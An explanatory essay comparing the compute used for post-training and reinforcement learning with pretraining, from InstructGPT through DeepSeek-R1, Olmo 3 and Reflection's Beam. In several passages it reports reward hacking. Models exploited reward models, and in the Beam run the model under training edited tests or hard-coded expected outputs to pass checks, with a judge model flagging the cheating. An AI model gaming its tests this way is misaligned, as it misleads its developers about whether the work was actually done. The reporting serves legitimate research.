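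Those comparisons would take only 0.15 percent as much compute as pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model. To reach one percent, Meta would have needed about 9.4 million comparisons, which would have cost $47 million to $190 million. Longer reinforcement learning would have added compute without more labels, but only until over-optimisation set in.

A model's judgements cost less than a cent each, but in Lambert's experience they only became good enough for RLHF with GPT-4-class models. Even then, companies kept buying human data. Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and model preferences as consistent but with biases that training can pass on.

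Buying human data also took planning. In Lambert's example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. If the customer's training system isn't ready, the comparisons go out of date, because they compare answers from a model the customer has since replaced. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

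### Llama 2: five rounds of RLHF

Meta began Llama 2's post-training with public instruction datasets, then replaced millions of those examples with 27,540 written to its own standards. Its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and found that the instruction-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they moved the labelling effort to comparisons between model answers.

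The comparisons arrived weekly, and Meta used them to train new reward models and five versions of the chat model. The first four versions relied on rejection sampling, which means training the model on answers picked by best-of-n sampling. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta began including the best answers from all earlier rounds in the training data. Meta added PPO after the fourth version.

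The published settings allow a rough estimate of the compute used in the final post-training runs for the 70-billion-parameter model, relative to pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate does not come from Meta.

| Part | Assumption | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Two passes, every example fills the 4,096-token window | 0.01% |
| Two reward models | Each trains once on all 2.9 million comparisons, Meta's and public ones | 0.35% |
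| PPO | 400 batches of 512 answers, 800 tokens each with the conversation, 20N FLOP per token | 0.03% |

The first two lines are upper limits, and the three together come to about 0.4 percent of pretraining compute. Rejection sampling is harder to estimate because it depends on how many answers the model generated. Generating a token and scoring it with two reward models takes 6N FLOPs, the same as pretraining on it, so 25 million answers of this length would add another one percent. Meta could have generated that many from a million prompts, with 25 answers to each, so Llama 2's post-training may have used somewhat more than one percent of its pretraining compute.

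PPO's share of pretraining compute was probably larger when measured in GPU-hours. Each batch took about 330 seconds on the largest model, so 400 batches took 37 hours. If the run used about 470 chips, that would equal one percent of the GPU-hours for pretraining, over thirty times the share estimated in FLOP. Generation was a problem here too, because Meta had spread the model's parameters across many chips to train it efficiently. This made generation about 20 times slower until Meta's engineers gathered the parameters on each machine first.

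Meta's researchers found that their reward models were still improving with more comparisons, and they expected additional labels to help. The price of labels therefore limited Llama 2, even if each additional comparison helped less than the one before.

### Llama 3: models write the data

By 2024, post-training had moved from InstructGPT's simple three-step recipe to repeated rounds, several training methods and a mixture of human and model-written data, as *Tulu 3* (2024) describes. For Llama 3, for example, Meta collected new preference data between rounds and used the best model so far to write answers for the next round. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, Meta also tried PPO but chose DPO, which needed less compute for large models and performed better.

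Models wrote most of the instruction-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the breakdown for languages other than English:

| Source of multilingual examples | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing language datasets | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning problems | 34.6% |
| The model's own best-scoring answers | 18.8% |
| Written by people | 2.4% |

Meta generated more than 2.7 million programming examples. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse, so Meta checked the answers by running the code. The model wrote a solution and tests for it, and Meta gave the model any errors so it could try again. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta kept only solutions that passed every check.

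Even this took little compute compared with pretraining. If generating each of the 2.7 million examples took ten calls to the largest model, at a thousand tokens per call, the total would have been about 0.06 percent of the compute used to pretrain that model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

A helper model probably took much more compute. To get better programming data, Meta split off a copy of the model during pretraining and trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code. This "code expert" then helped collect human annotations and write answers for Llama 3. If it was as large as the main model, its extra training took about 6 percent as much compute as the main model's pretraining. A count of only the released model's training runs would leave this extra training out. It was also ordinary next-token training, like Minerva's, so whether it counts as post-training is debatable.

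### DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 GPU-hours

The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the few official breakdowns by stage, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | GPU-hours (H800) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

DeepSeek's post-training took 0.2 percent as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. That is less than two and a half hours on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $10,000. The ratio in FLOP may have been even lower, because reinforcement learning usually takes up a larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOP.

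But DeepSeek-V3 got some of its abilities from another model, through a process called distillation. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which it had trained to reason at length, to teach V3 to check and reflect on its work. The 5,000 GPU-hours cover V3's own post-training, not the reinforcement learning that gave the R1 model those habits. They also exclude earlier research and experiments. The figure therefore shows how little compute it takes to pass on skills that another model already has, but it is much weaker evidence of the compute needed to develop them.

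Generating data for post-training can also use a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, used 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate post-training data and filter prompts for Olmo 3, a family of open models from late 2025. These GPUs were slower than the ones Ai2 used for training, so the hours aren't comparable, but the work used slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined, including pretraining.

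### The objection from development

Finding a post-training recipe that works also takes compute, and Lambert thinks it can easily take 10 to 100 times as much as the last few training runs. For Tülu 3, his team at Ai2 ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. He estimates that the project cost more than $1 million, although Ai2 bought no human data for it.

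Small experiments can together use more compute than the final run. If each one uses as many tokens as the final run, a thousand experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model take as much compute as 100 final runs at 70 billion parameters, or 17 at 405 billion. These multiples are roughly in Lambert's range, though many of Tülu 3's experiments were probably shorter, and some only tested a model without training it.

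If Lambert's range of 10 to 100 times applied to InstructGPT, the 1.8 percent for final runs would become 18 to 180 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The high end is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' statement that their data collection and compute, including experiments, cost a fraction of what was spent on GPT-3. InstructGPT's recipe also had fewer stages to develop than Tülu 3's. But even the low end would be ten times the usual figure of 1.8 percent.

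This calculation also leaves out the compute used to develop pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into the final runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute.

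| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated training cost. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

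If pretraining and post-training each took ten times as much compute as their final runs, InstructGPT's ratio would still be 1.8 percent. Denain and Wu didn't separate the two stages, so their estimates can't show whether total compute exceeded final-run compute by the same factor in both. Ai2's records for Olmo 3 make that comparison possible for one laboratory.

### Olmo 3's accounts

Morrison and colleagues divided the GPU-hours for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models into final runs and development at each stage. Mid-training is a short stage of further next-token training on selected data. Its row in the table also includes experiments with the data mixture and training on longer texts.

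| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | All ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixture | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 40 |
| Instruction tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 14 |
| DPO | 67,000 | 1,900 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 12 |

The objection is therefore partly right. Including development, Olmo 3's post-training took 13 times as many GPU-hours as its final runs alone. The equivalent figure was 3.2 times for pretraining, or 4.9 times for pretraining and mid-training combined. If mid-training counts as part of pretraining, post-training used 10 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining in the final runs, and 27 percent when development is included for both.

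Applying the same multipliers to InstructGPT would raise its 1.8 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. This is only an illustration, because Ai2 was developing reasoning models with a longer recipe, and the figures are in GPU-hours. It is still fairer than multiplying only the post-training compute by 10 or 100.

The line between final and development runs is also partly a convention. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained four copies of the 32-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning, each with a different learning rate, and then merged two of them. Morrison and colleagues count those two as final runs, which leaves the other two as development, though all four ran during the same 36 hours.

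Ettinger and colleagues report that producing the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Pretraining, including mid-training, took about 47 days and post-training took 9. Post-training therefore took about 19 percent as long as pretraining, but the 9 days included evaluations, unstable hardware and periods when jobs used only part of the cluster. Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. This more than tripled the post-training time, but used only about half as many GPU-hours as the full cluster provides in 9 days.

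Olmo 3 also allows a direct comparison between an ordinary assistant, Instruct, and a reasoning model, Think, with the same 32-billion-parameter base. Ai2 first trained both on the same reasoning examples, because it found that doing so improved Instruct's mathematics and coding without making its answers longer.

| Final runs, in GPU-hours | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning examples (shared) | 18,070 | 18,070 |
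| Instruction tuning | 647 | None |
| DPO | 775 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,706 | 95,900 |
| Total | 25,198 | 114,631 |
| Relative to pretraining and mid-training | 2.3% | 10.4% |

Without the shared reasoning stage, Instruct's ratio is 0.6 percent. That puts a 2025 assistant in about the same range as InstructGPT, but here the GPU-hours were measured for every stage.

Reinforcement learning for Instruct used about 0.5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining but only about 0.01 percent as many FLOP, assuming 8N FLOP for each of the roughly 564 million tokens the trainer processed. Some of the gap may come from answers that Ai2 generated but didn't train on. Much of it comes from slow generation and waiting. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips updating the model spent about 75 percent of the time idle, waiting for new answers.

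Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all the difference between the two versions. During this training, Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, over 40 times the length of the answers Meta's labellers compared for Llama 2. An automatic check could score many of Think's answers.

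## September 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning grows from a small base

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed scores on competition mathematics rising steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the compute axis had no numbers. DeepSeek has given the best public account of such training. It released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025 and published its GPU-hours that September.

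### Automatic checks instead of reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the V3 base model without instruction tuning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program scored them. The program compared final answers with known ones for mathematics and ran the code on test cases for programming. Answers also earned a reward for keeping the reasoning inside the required tags.

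GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, calculates each answer's advantage from its own reward rᵢ and the rewards r for all 16 answers:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the check provides no training signal.

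Over-optimisation had been the main reason to keep RLHF short, and DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models exploit them during training. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports, for example, that during about 700 steps of training against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the language model's success on programming contest problems fell.

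Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its accuracy on level 5, the hardest level, of another set of mathematics problems rose from about 55 to 90 percent. It learned from 5.3 million answers, about 35 times as many as Anthropic had used in 2022 before its two reward models began to disagree. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the KL penalty no longer held the model near its starting point. Moving away from that point did not make the reward less reliable, because the reward depended on whether answers were correct.

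Automatic checks also removed most of the cost of human judgement. Paying people $5 a comparison to judge 5.3 million answers in pairs would have cost about $13 million. A program can check that many answers without that expense, and without a reward model to over-optimise, as long as the check is reliable and someone supplies the questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of DeepSeek's paper, concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation.

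Preference training was still necessary but remained short. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages. The last stage was a reinforcement learning run of 1,700 steps, which used preference rewards only in the final 400 because using them for longer risked reward hacking. That run raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how much a judge likes a model's answers, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised its AIME score only from 78.1 to 79.8.

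### Longer answers

Post-training had also needed little compute because small sets of examples worked well, but R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any. DeepSeek left them out because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's answers. R1-Zero developed these habits by trial and error, which took millions of attempts.

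Each attempt also grew longer, although DeepSeek didn't reward length. Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* inferred from DeepSeek's charts that R1-Zero's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 by the end. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, and both length and accuracy jumped when the cap rose. Generating and training on a 4,000-token answer takes 17 times as much compute as doing the same with an average answer from Llama 2's human comparisons, and counting attention would raise that ratio.

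### DeepSeek-R1's compute

DeepSeek's supplement gives the GPU-hours for each part of the project. The percentages below are relative to V3's pretraining, which took 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

| Part | GPU-hours (H800) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating data for instruction tuning | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
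| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

R1's total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 29 times the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training. The two models share a base, so this is an unusually clean comparison between an ordinary assistant and a reasoning model, although V3 had learned some of its reasoning from an earlier R1 model.

R1's ratio depends on whether R1-Zero counts as a final run or as development. DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base model, not from R1-Zero, and used R1-Zero partly as a source of examples. If R1-Zero counts as development, the ratio falls to 1.7 percent, about the same as InstructGPT's. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

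Before these figures came out, Epoch AI had estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20 percent of V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek hadn't yet disclosed how many answers it generated per step, so Epoch used numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which turned out to be far too high. Epoch had called them its biggest source of uncertainty.

| | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's published setting |
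|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Total tokens, at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |

R1-Zero generated about a hundredth of the answers in Epoch's estimate but used about a fifth of the GPU-hours the estimate implies. The gap in GPU-hours was smaller because Epoch also overestimated how efficiently reinforcement learning would use the chips, which partly offset the first error. It assumed they would run at around 23 percent of their top speed, about the same as in pretraining, and considered 5 percent unrealistically low.

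The published settings imply an even lower figure. GRPO with a reference model takes 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so with 37 billion active parameters, 21 billion tokens take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. This assumes that answers averaged 4,000 tokens, and the figure would double if they averaged 8,000. The chips could have performed about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 hours, so utilisation was only about 1.5 to 3 percent. These rough calculations leave out the extra attention in long answers. By this count, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used between 0.2 and 0.5 percent as many FLOP as pretraining, but 3.8 percent as many GPU-hours.

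Waiting for the longest answers could account for much of the lost time. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in each of 650 rounds, and the run took 198 hours on 512 chips, or about 18 minutes a round. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers, a 32,768-token answer takes 11 minutes and a 65,536-token answer takes 22. If every round included one answer that reached the length limit, generating those answers would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. DeepSeek used a method that speeds up the slowest answers, so the real figure was probably lower.

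*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes the cost of generating long answers to slow memory. Memory speed may have mattered less for V3, which Epoch considers an exception because its attention method reads less memory and performs more arithmetic than usual.

By DeepSeek's own figures, R1's post-training used 5.5 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining. This measurement supersedes the 20 percent estimate that still circulates. Comparing it with InstructGPT's 1.8 percent exaggerates the growth in computation, however, because the InstructGPT figure may be a ratio of FLOPs rather than GPU-hours.

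### Reasoning copied from other models

A developer can also skip most of the trial and error by training on another model's reasoning. In the R1 project, DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base model on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1. If each example had 8,000 tokens, as Epoch guessed, two or three passes would take 0.09 to 0.13 percent of V3's pretraining compute, a share no larger than instruction tuning took for InstructGPT. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same examples, and they became strong at reasoning. Epoch suggested that this was a reason for companies such as OpenAI to keep their models' reasoning secret.

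Epoch AI examined two more models that learned this way before their reinforcement learning began.

| Model | Source of copied reasoning | Reinforcement learning compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | DeepSeek-R1 | About 10²³ FLOP | Below 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | o3-mini | Below 10²⁰ FLOP | Below 0.01% |

The Phi-4 figure comes from 90 steps with 64 problems each and eight answers per problem, or about 46,000 answers. Epoch assumed an average of 10,000 tokens per answer, an estimate it read off a graph. That makes 460 million tokens for a 14-billion-parameter model, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. InstructGPT's RLHF had used more than five times as many answers.

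Copying explains Llama-Nemotron's low ratio less well than it explains Phi-4's. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, nearly as many hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 together, and on faster chips. Llama-Nemotron's ratio is low mainly because Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took more than eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's.

Neither figure includes the compute that trained the teacher or generated its examples. Good benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a model has had, and Epoch warned against using these two to judge frontier models such as o1 and o3.

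Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 itself had depended on learning from rivals' outputs. But they acknowledge in their supplement that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from those models.

### What a tenfold step costs

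Starting from a low ratio makes growth cheap at first. At a post-training ratio of r, multiplying post-training by ten multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

The table starts from 1 percent and holds pretraining fixed at 1.

| Tenfold steps | Post-training ratio | Total compute | Increase from the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 2 | 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
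| 3 | 1,000% | 11.0 | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds very little to total training compute, the second nearly doubles the total, and each later one multiplies it by almost ten. Starting from 0.3 percent instead of 3 percent allows one more tenfold increase before post-training matches pretraining. Under either starting ratio, further increases eventually require much more total compute, and the uncertainty about the ratio shifts that point by about one tenfold increase.

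Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary models they were built on. On three science and mathematics tests, their scores rose about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. Part of the gain came from longer answers, which take more compute each time someone uses the model. Epoch called the estimate highly uncertain, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it looked at showed no improvement.

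In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay arguing for controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that all companies were spending only small amounts on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could produce good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected it to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

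Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If pretraining cost $30 million, increasing reinforcement learning spending from $100,000 to $1 million would raise the total by 3 percent, while increasing it further to $100 million would more than quadruple the total. It isn't clear whether his $100,000 and $1 million figures describe real models, but DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 falls between them. Amodei also said DeepSeek-V3 had received only the "tiny amount of RL training" typical before reasoning models, which is consistent with the low ratios of earlier years, though he gave no number.

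In May 2025, Epoch AI used the same idea to forecast when the growth of reinforcement learning would slow. OpenAI's o3, announced months after o1, had used ten times its training compute, a figure that almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, within about a year it would match the largest training runs, which at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

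Epoch took its estimate for R1 as a rough baseline. Going from 6 × 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.2 tenfold steps, or seven to eleven months at that pace. Starting from R1's measured share of GPU-hours would add half a step, or about two months. The forecast therefore depended more on whether the pace would last than on the error about R1. Epoch listed reasons it might not last, including a shortage of suitable problems and the unknown cost of experiments.

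xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggesting that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Ord's case that cheap scaling would end

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, combined this arithmetic with a claim that each increase in reinforcement learning achieves little. OpenAI's charts for o1 show AIME scores rising with the logarithm of compute. Letting the model think with 100 times as many tokens raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord calculated that, at that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, with scores rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

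By this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as many tokens per answer. Ord argued that this was a good trade for o3. If total training compute rose only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining, OpenAI used about 9 percent more compute, once, for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the compute needed for every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly ten. In November 2025, he expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled with so little additional compute.

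Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning compute had already grown a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Growth from 1 percent of pretraining compute to parity with it is only a hundredfold, so his estimate must start from a much smaller amount than a finished model's post-training compute, perhaps the earliest points on OpenAI's curves.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to Ord that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The first point is hard to dispute, because the training curves cover a single mathematics exam and Ord knew of no other such curves from OpenAI. The second point bears more on his worry about the price of using the models than on his calculations about training.

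The comparison with longer thinking is also limited because an ordinary base model can't make good use of 100 times as many tokens. Ord himself found that reinforcement learning made chains of thought about 30 times as long productive in one of Anthropic's models, so reinforcement learning and longer thinking aren't simple substitutes.

### Information per token

Ord had offered a reason for the poor returns in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token in the text tells the model something. Early on this can be as much as 16 bits, and for most of the run it is about 3 bits, since the model can already guess much of what comes next. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model has to write a whole answer before it learns whether it succeeded. If the chance of success is p, the result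 carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For a long software task that takes a million tokens, it is at most a millionth of a bit per token.

An answer yields even less information when the model rarely succeeds, only 0.08 bits at a 1 percent success rate. *Bits per sample* argues that success rates are this low for most of training, because raising the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 may take as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Each answer becomes informative only near the end. A strong base model avoids much of this slow early phase. R1-Zero started at 15.6 percent on AIME, and at that rate each answer already yields 0.6 bits.

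By this argument, all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's answers together supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 670 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining text supplied about 5.5 terabytes, some eight million times as much. Yet training on the feedback from those answers raised the AIME score fivefold. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much a model improves, at least when the bits determine which of its existing habits are strengthened.

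Ord anticipated part of this reply. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he noted that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment usually isn't. Developers can also raise the limit by giving partial credit. He guessed that, because information was scarce, models would improve greatly at the tasks companies trained them on and less at everything else.

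Low information per token also can't explain by itself why OpenAI's curve for reinforcement learning is shallow. If information per token were low by a constant factor, every gain would need more compute by the same factor, which would shift the curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Answers that get longer during training would change the slope. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as R1-Zero's roughly did, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute yields only ten times as many updates.

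## 2026: reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining

Reflection AI used more than twice as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Beam, an open model released in October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.9 days of pretraining on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, then about four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same chips. That is about 3.2 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for reinforcement learning, a ratio of 2.2. Lambert puts the ratio at more than 1.7, based on an earlier announcement in which Reflection AI said only that pretraining took under four weeks.

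Several details could change the ratio, though none would bring it near one percent. Reflection assigned at most 10,500 chips to the run and resized part of the cluster along the way, so the average may have been lower. Mid-training took another 94 hours. If it also ran on 6,144 chips, counting it with pretraining lowers the ratio to about 1.9. Excluding the 1.7 of 21.9 days that the pretraining cluster spent on other work would raise the ratio.

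It is less clear whether the four-week run counts as a final run, because the weights that users download never went through it. The run trained an "agentic expert", a version of Beam specialised in mathematics, science, programming and tasks that take many steps with tools. Reflection trained a second expert for conversation and safety. It then went back to the mid-trained model, fine-tuned it on examples from both experts, and trained it to match the experts' probabilities for each token in new answers it wrote.

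The same question arose with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but the case for counting the run is stronger here because the last stage was meant to reproduce what the experts had learned. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the released model scored 81.1 and the agentic expert 80.6.

### From chip-time to FLOP

About 80 percent of the chips used for Beam's reinforcement learning were generating text, which uses chips inefficiently, so the ratio in FLOP must be lower than 2.2. Reflection doesn't give a FLOP count for this stage, but its other figures allow a rough estimate.

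By the usual rule, pretraining 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. During reinforcement learning, up to 1,920 chips updated the model. The estimate of reinforcement learning compute assumes that these chips ran for the full four weeks at 7.7 to 13.7 percent of their peak speed, the range Reflection measured when training on long texts in mid-training. It also assumes that the other chips processed each token used in the updates once or twice, at 2N FLOP each time.

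| Part of reinforcement learning | Estimated FLOP, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| Updating the model | 24–43% |
| Generating and reading text | 8–29% |
| Total | 32–71% |

The compute figure for updating the model is probably too high, because the chips used for updates sometimes waited for finished rollouts. The figure for generating rollouts may be too low, because the model had to reread long conversations whenever its weights changed, and some rollouts were never used in an update. The estimate also leaves out the compute used for attention, which matters more in long texts.

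The estimate implies 70,000 to 130,000 tokens per rollout, which is compatible with how long the rollouts took. The median rollout took 12 minutes, enough to generate 36,000 to 72,000 tokens at 50 to 100 tokens per second, and some of that time went to running tools. But a few rollouts lasted for hours, and the estimate also counts text the model only read, such as tool output.

Beam's reinforcement learning therefore probably took less computation than its pretraining, even though it took over twice as much chip-time. By either measure, its post-training was very different from InstructGPT's.

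DeepSeek-V3's pretraining also took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning on top of it took an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 percent as much. Reflection thus used roughly 70 to 300 times as many FLOP for reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had less than two years earlier.

### Eighty million attempts

Reflection reports more than 100 million rollouts, including trial runs and the final distillation. The main jobs produced more than 80 million, about 15 times as many as R1-Zero's training and 300 times as many as InstructGPT's.

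A run of this size would have wasted most of its chip time if every round had waited for its slowest answer, as in R1-Zero's training. About one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Reflection let generation and updating proceed separately. Up to 110,000 rollouts were in progress at once, and the model switched to new weights mid-answer when the updating chips produced them. On average, the tokens in a training batch came from a version of the model that was five updates old. Training stayed stable, partly because Reflection recorded which experts inside the network had processed each token and used the same ones in the update.

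The rewards also had to stay reliable over 80 million attempts. Most came from automatic checks, but a program that passes its tests isn't always correct. A model may edit the tests, or write code that returns the expected outputs without doing the work. A separate judge model therefore reviewed software and terminal solutions that had passed, and any it flagged as cheating scored no better than a failure. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model being trained found new ways to cheat.

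This arrangement is less open to over-optimisation than a reward model was in 2022. For these tasks the judge could only take a reward away, so the model couldn't earn one just by writing output the judge rated highly. The model could still learn to cheat in ways the judge failed to detect.

Reflection saw no plateau by the end of the run. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the agentic expert's score rose from 35 to 41 percent over the last fifth of training, after Reflection had added harder tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 while the model trained on no search tasks. The BrowseComp gain is some evidence against Ord's guess that reinforcement learning would mostly improve the skills it directly trained.

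Reflection also had a reason specific to Beam for running reinforcement learning so long. It wanted short answers, so it penalised the model for using more tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model penalised naively "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up takes the fewest tokens. With enough reinforcement learning, he said, the model learns to be both brief and correct.

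Good tasks were now the scarce resource. Reflection collected several million and kept nearly one million, discarding those that were too easy, too hard, badly specified or open to cheating. Tasks from outside vendors were good but expensive, so Reflection also built systems to generate its own. The 80 million rollouts amount to roughly 80 attempts per task, compared with about eight answers per prompt for InstructGPT.

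GPU-hours don't include some of the computing, such as running the sandboxes that software tasks need. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where the model can run commands. Marshall reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, on up to 883,006 virtual processors.

### Other models and whole companies

In December 2026, Lambert judged that reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining "on balance", and that much of the reinforcement learning compute went to generating rollouts. Few developers publish figures for both stages. The table lists the figures he compares. It also includes the earlier figures for Olmo 3.

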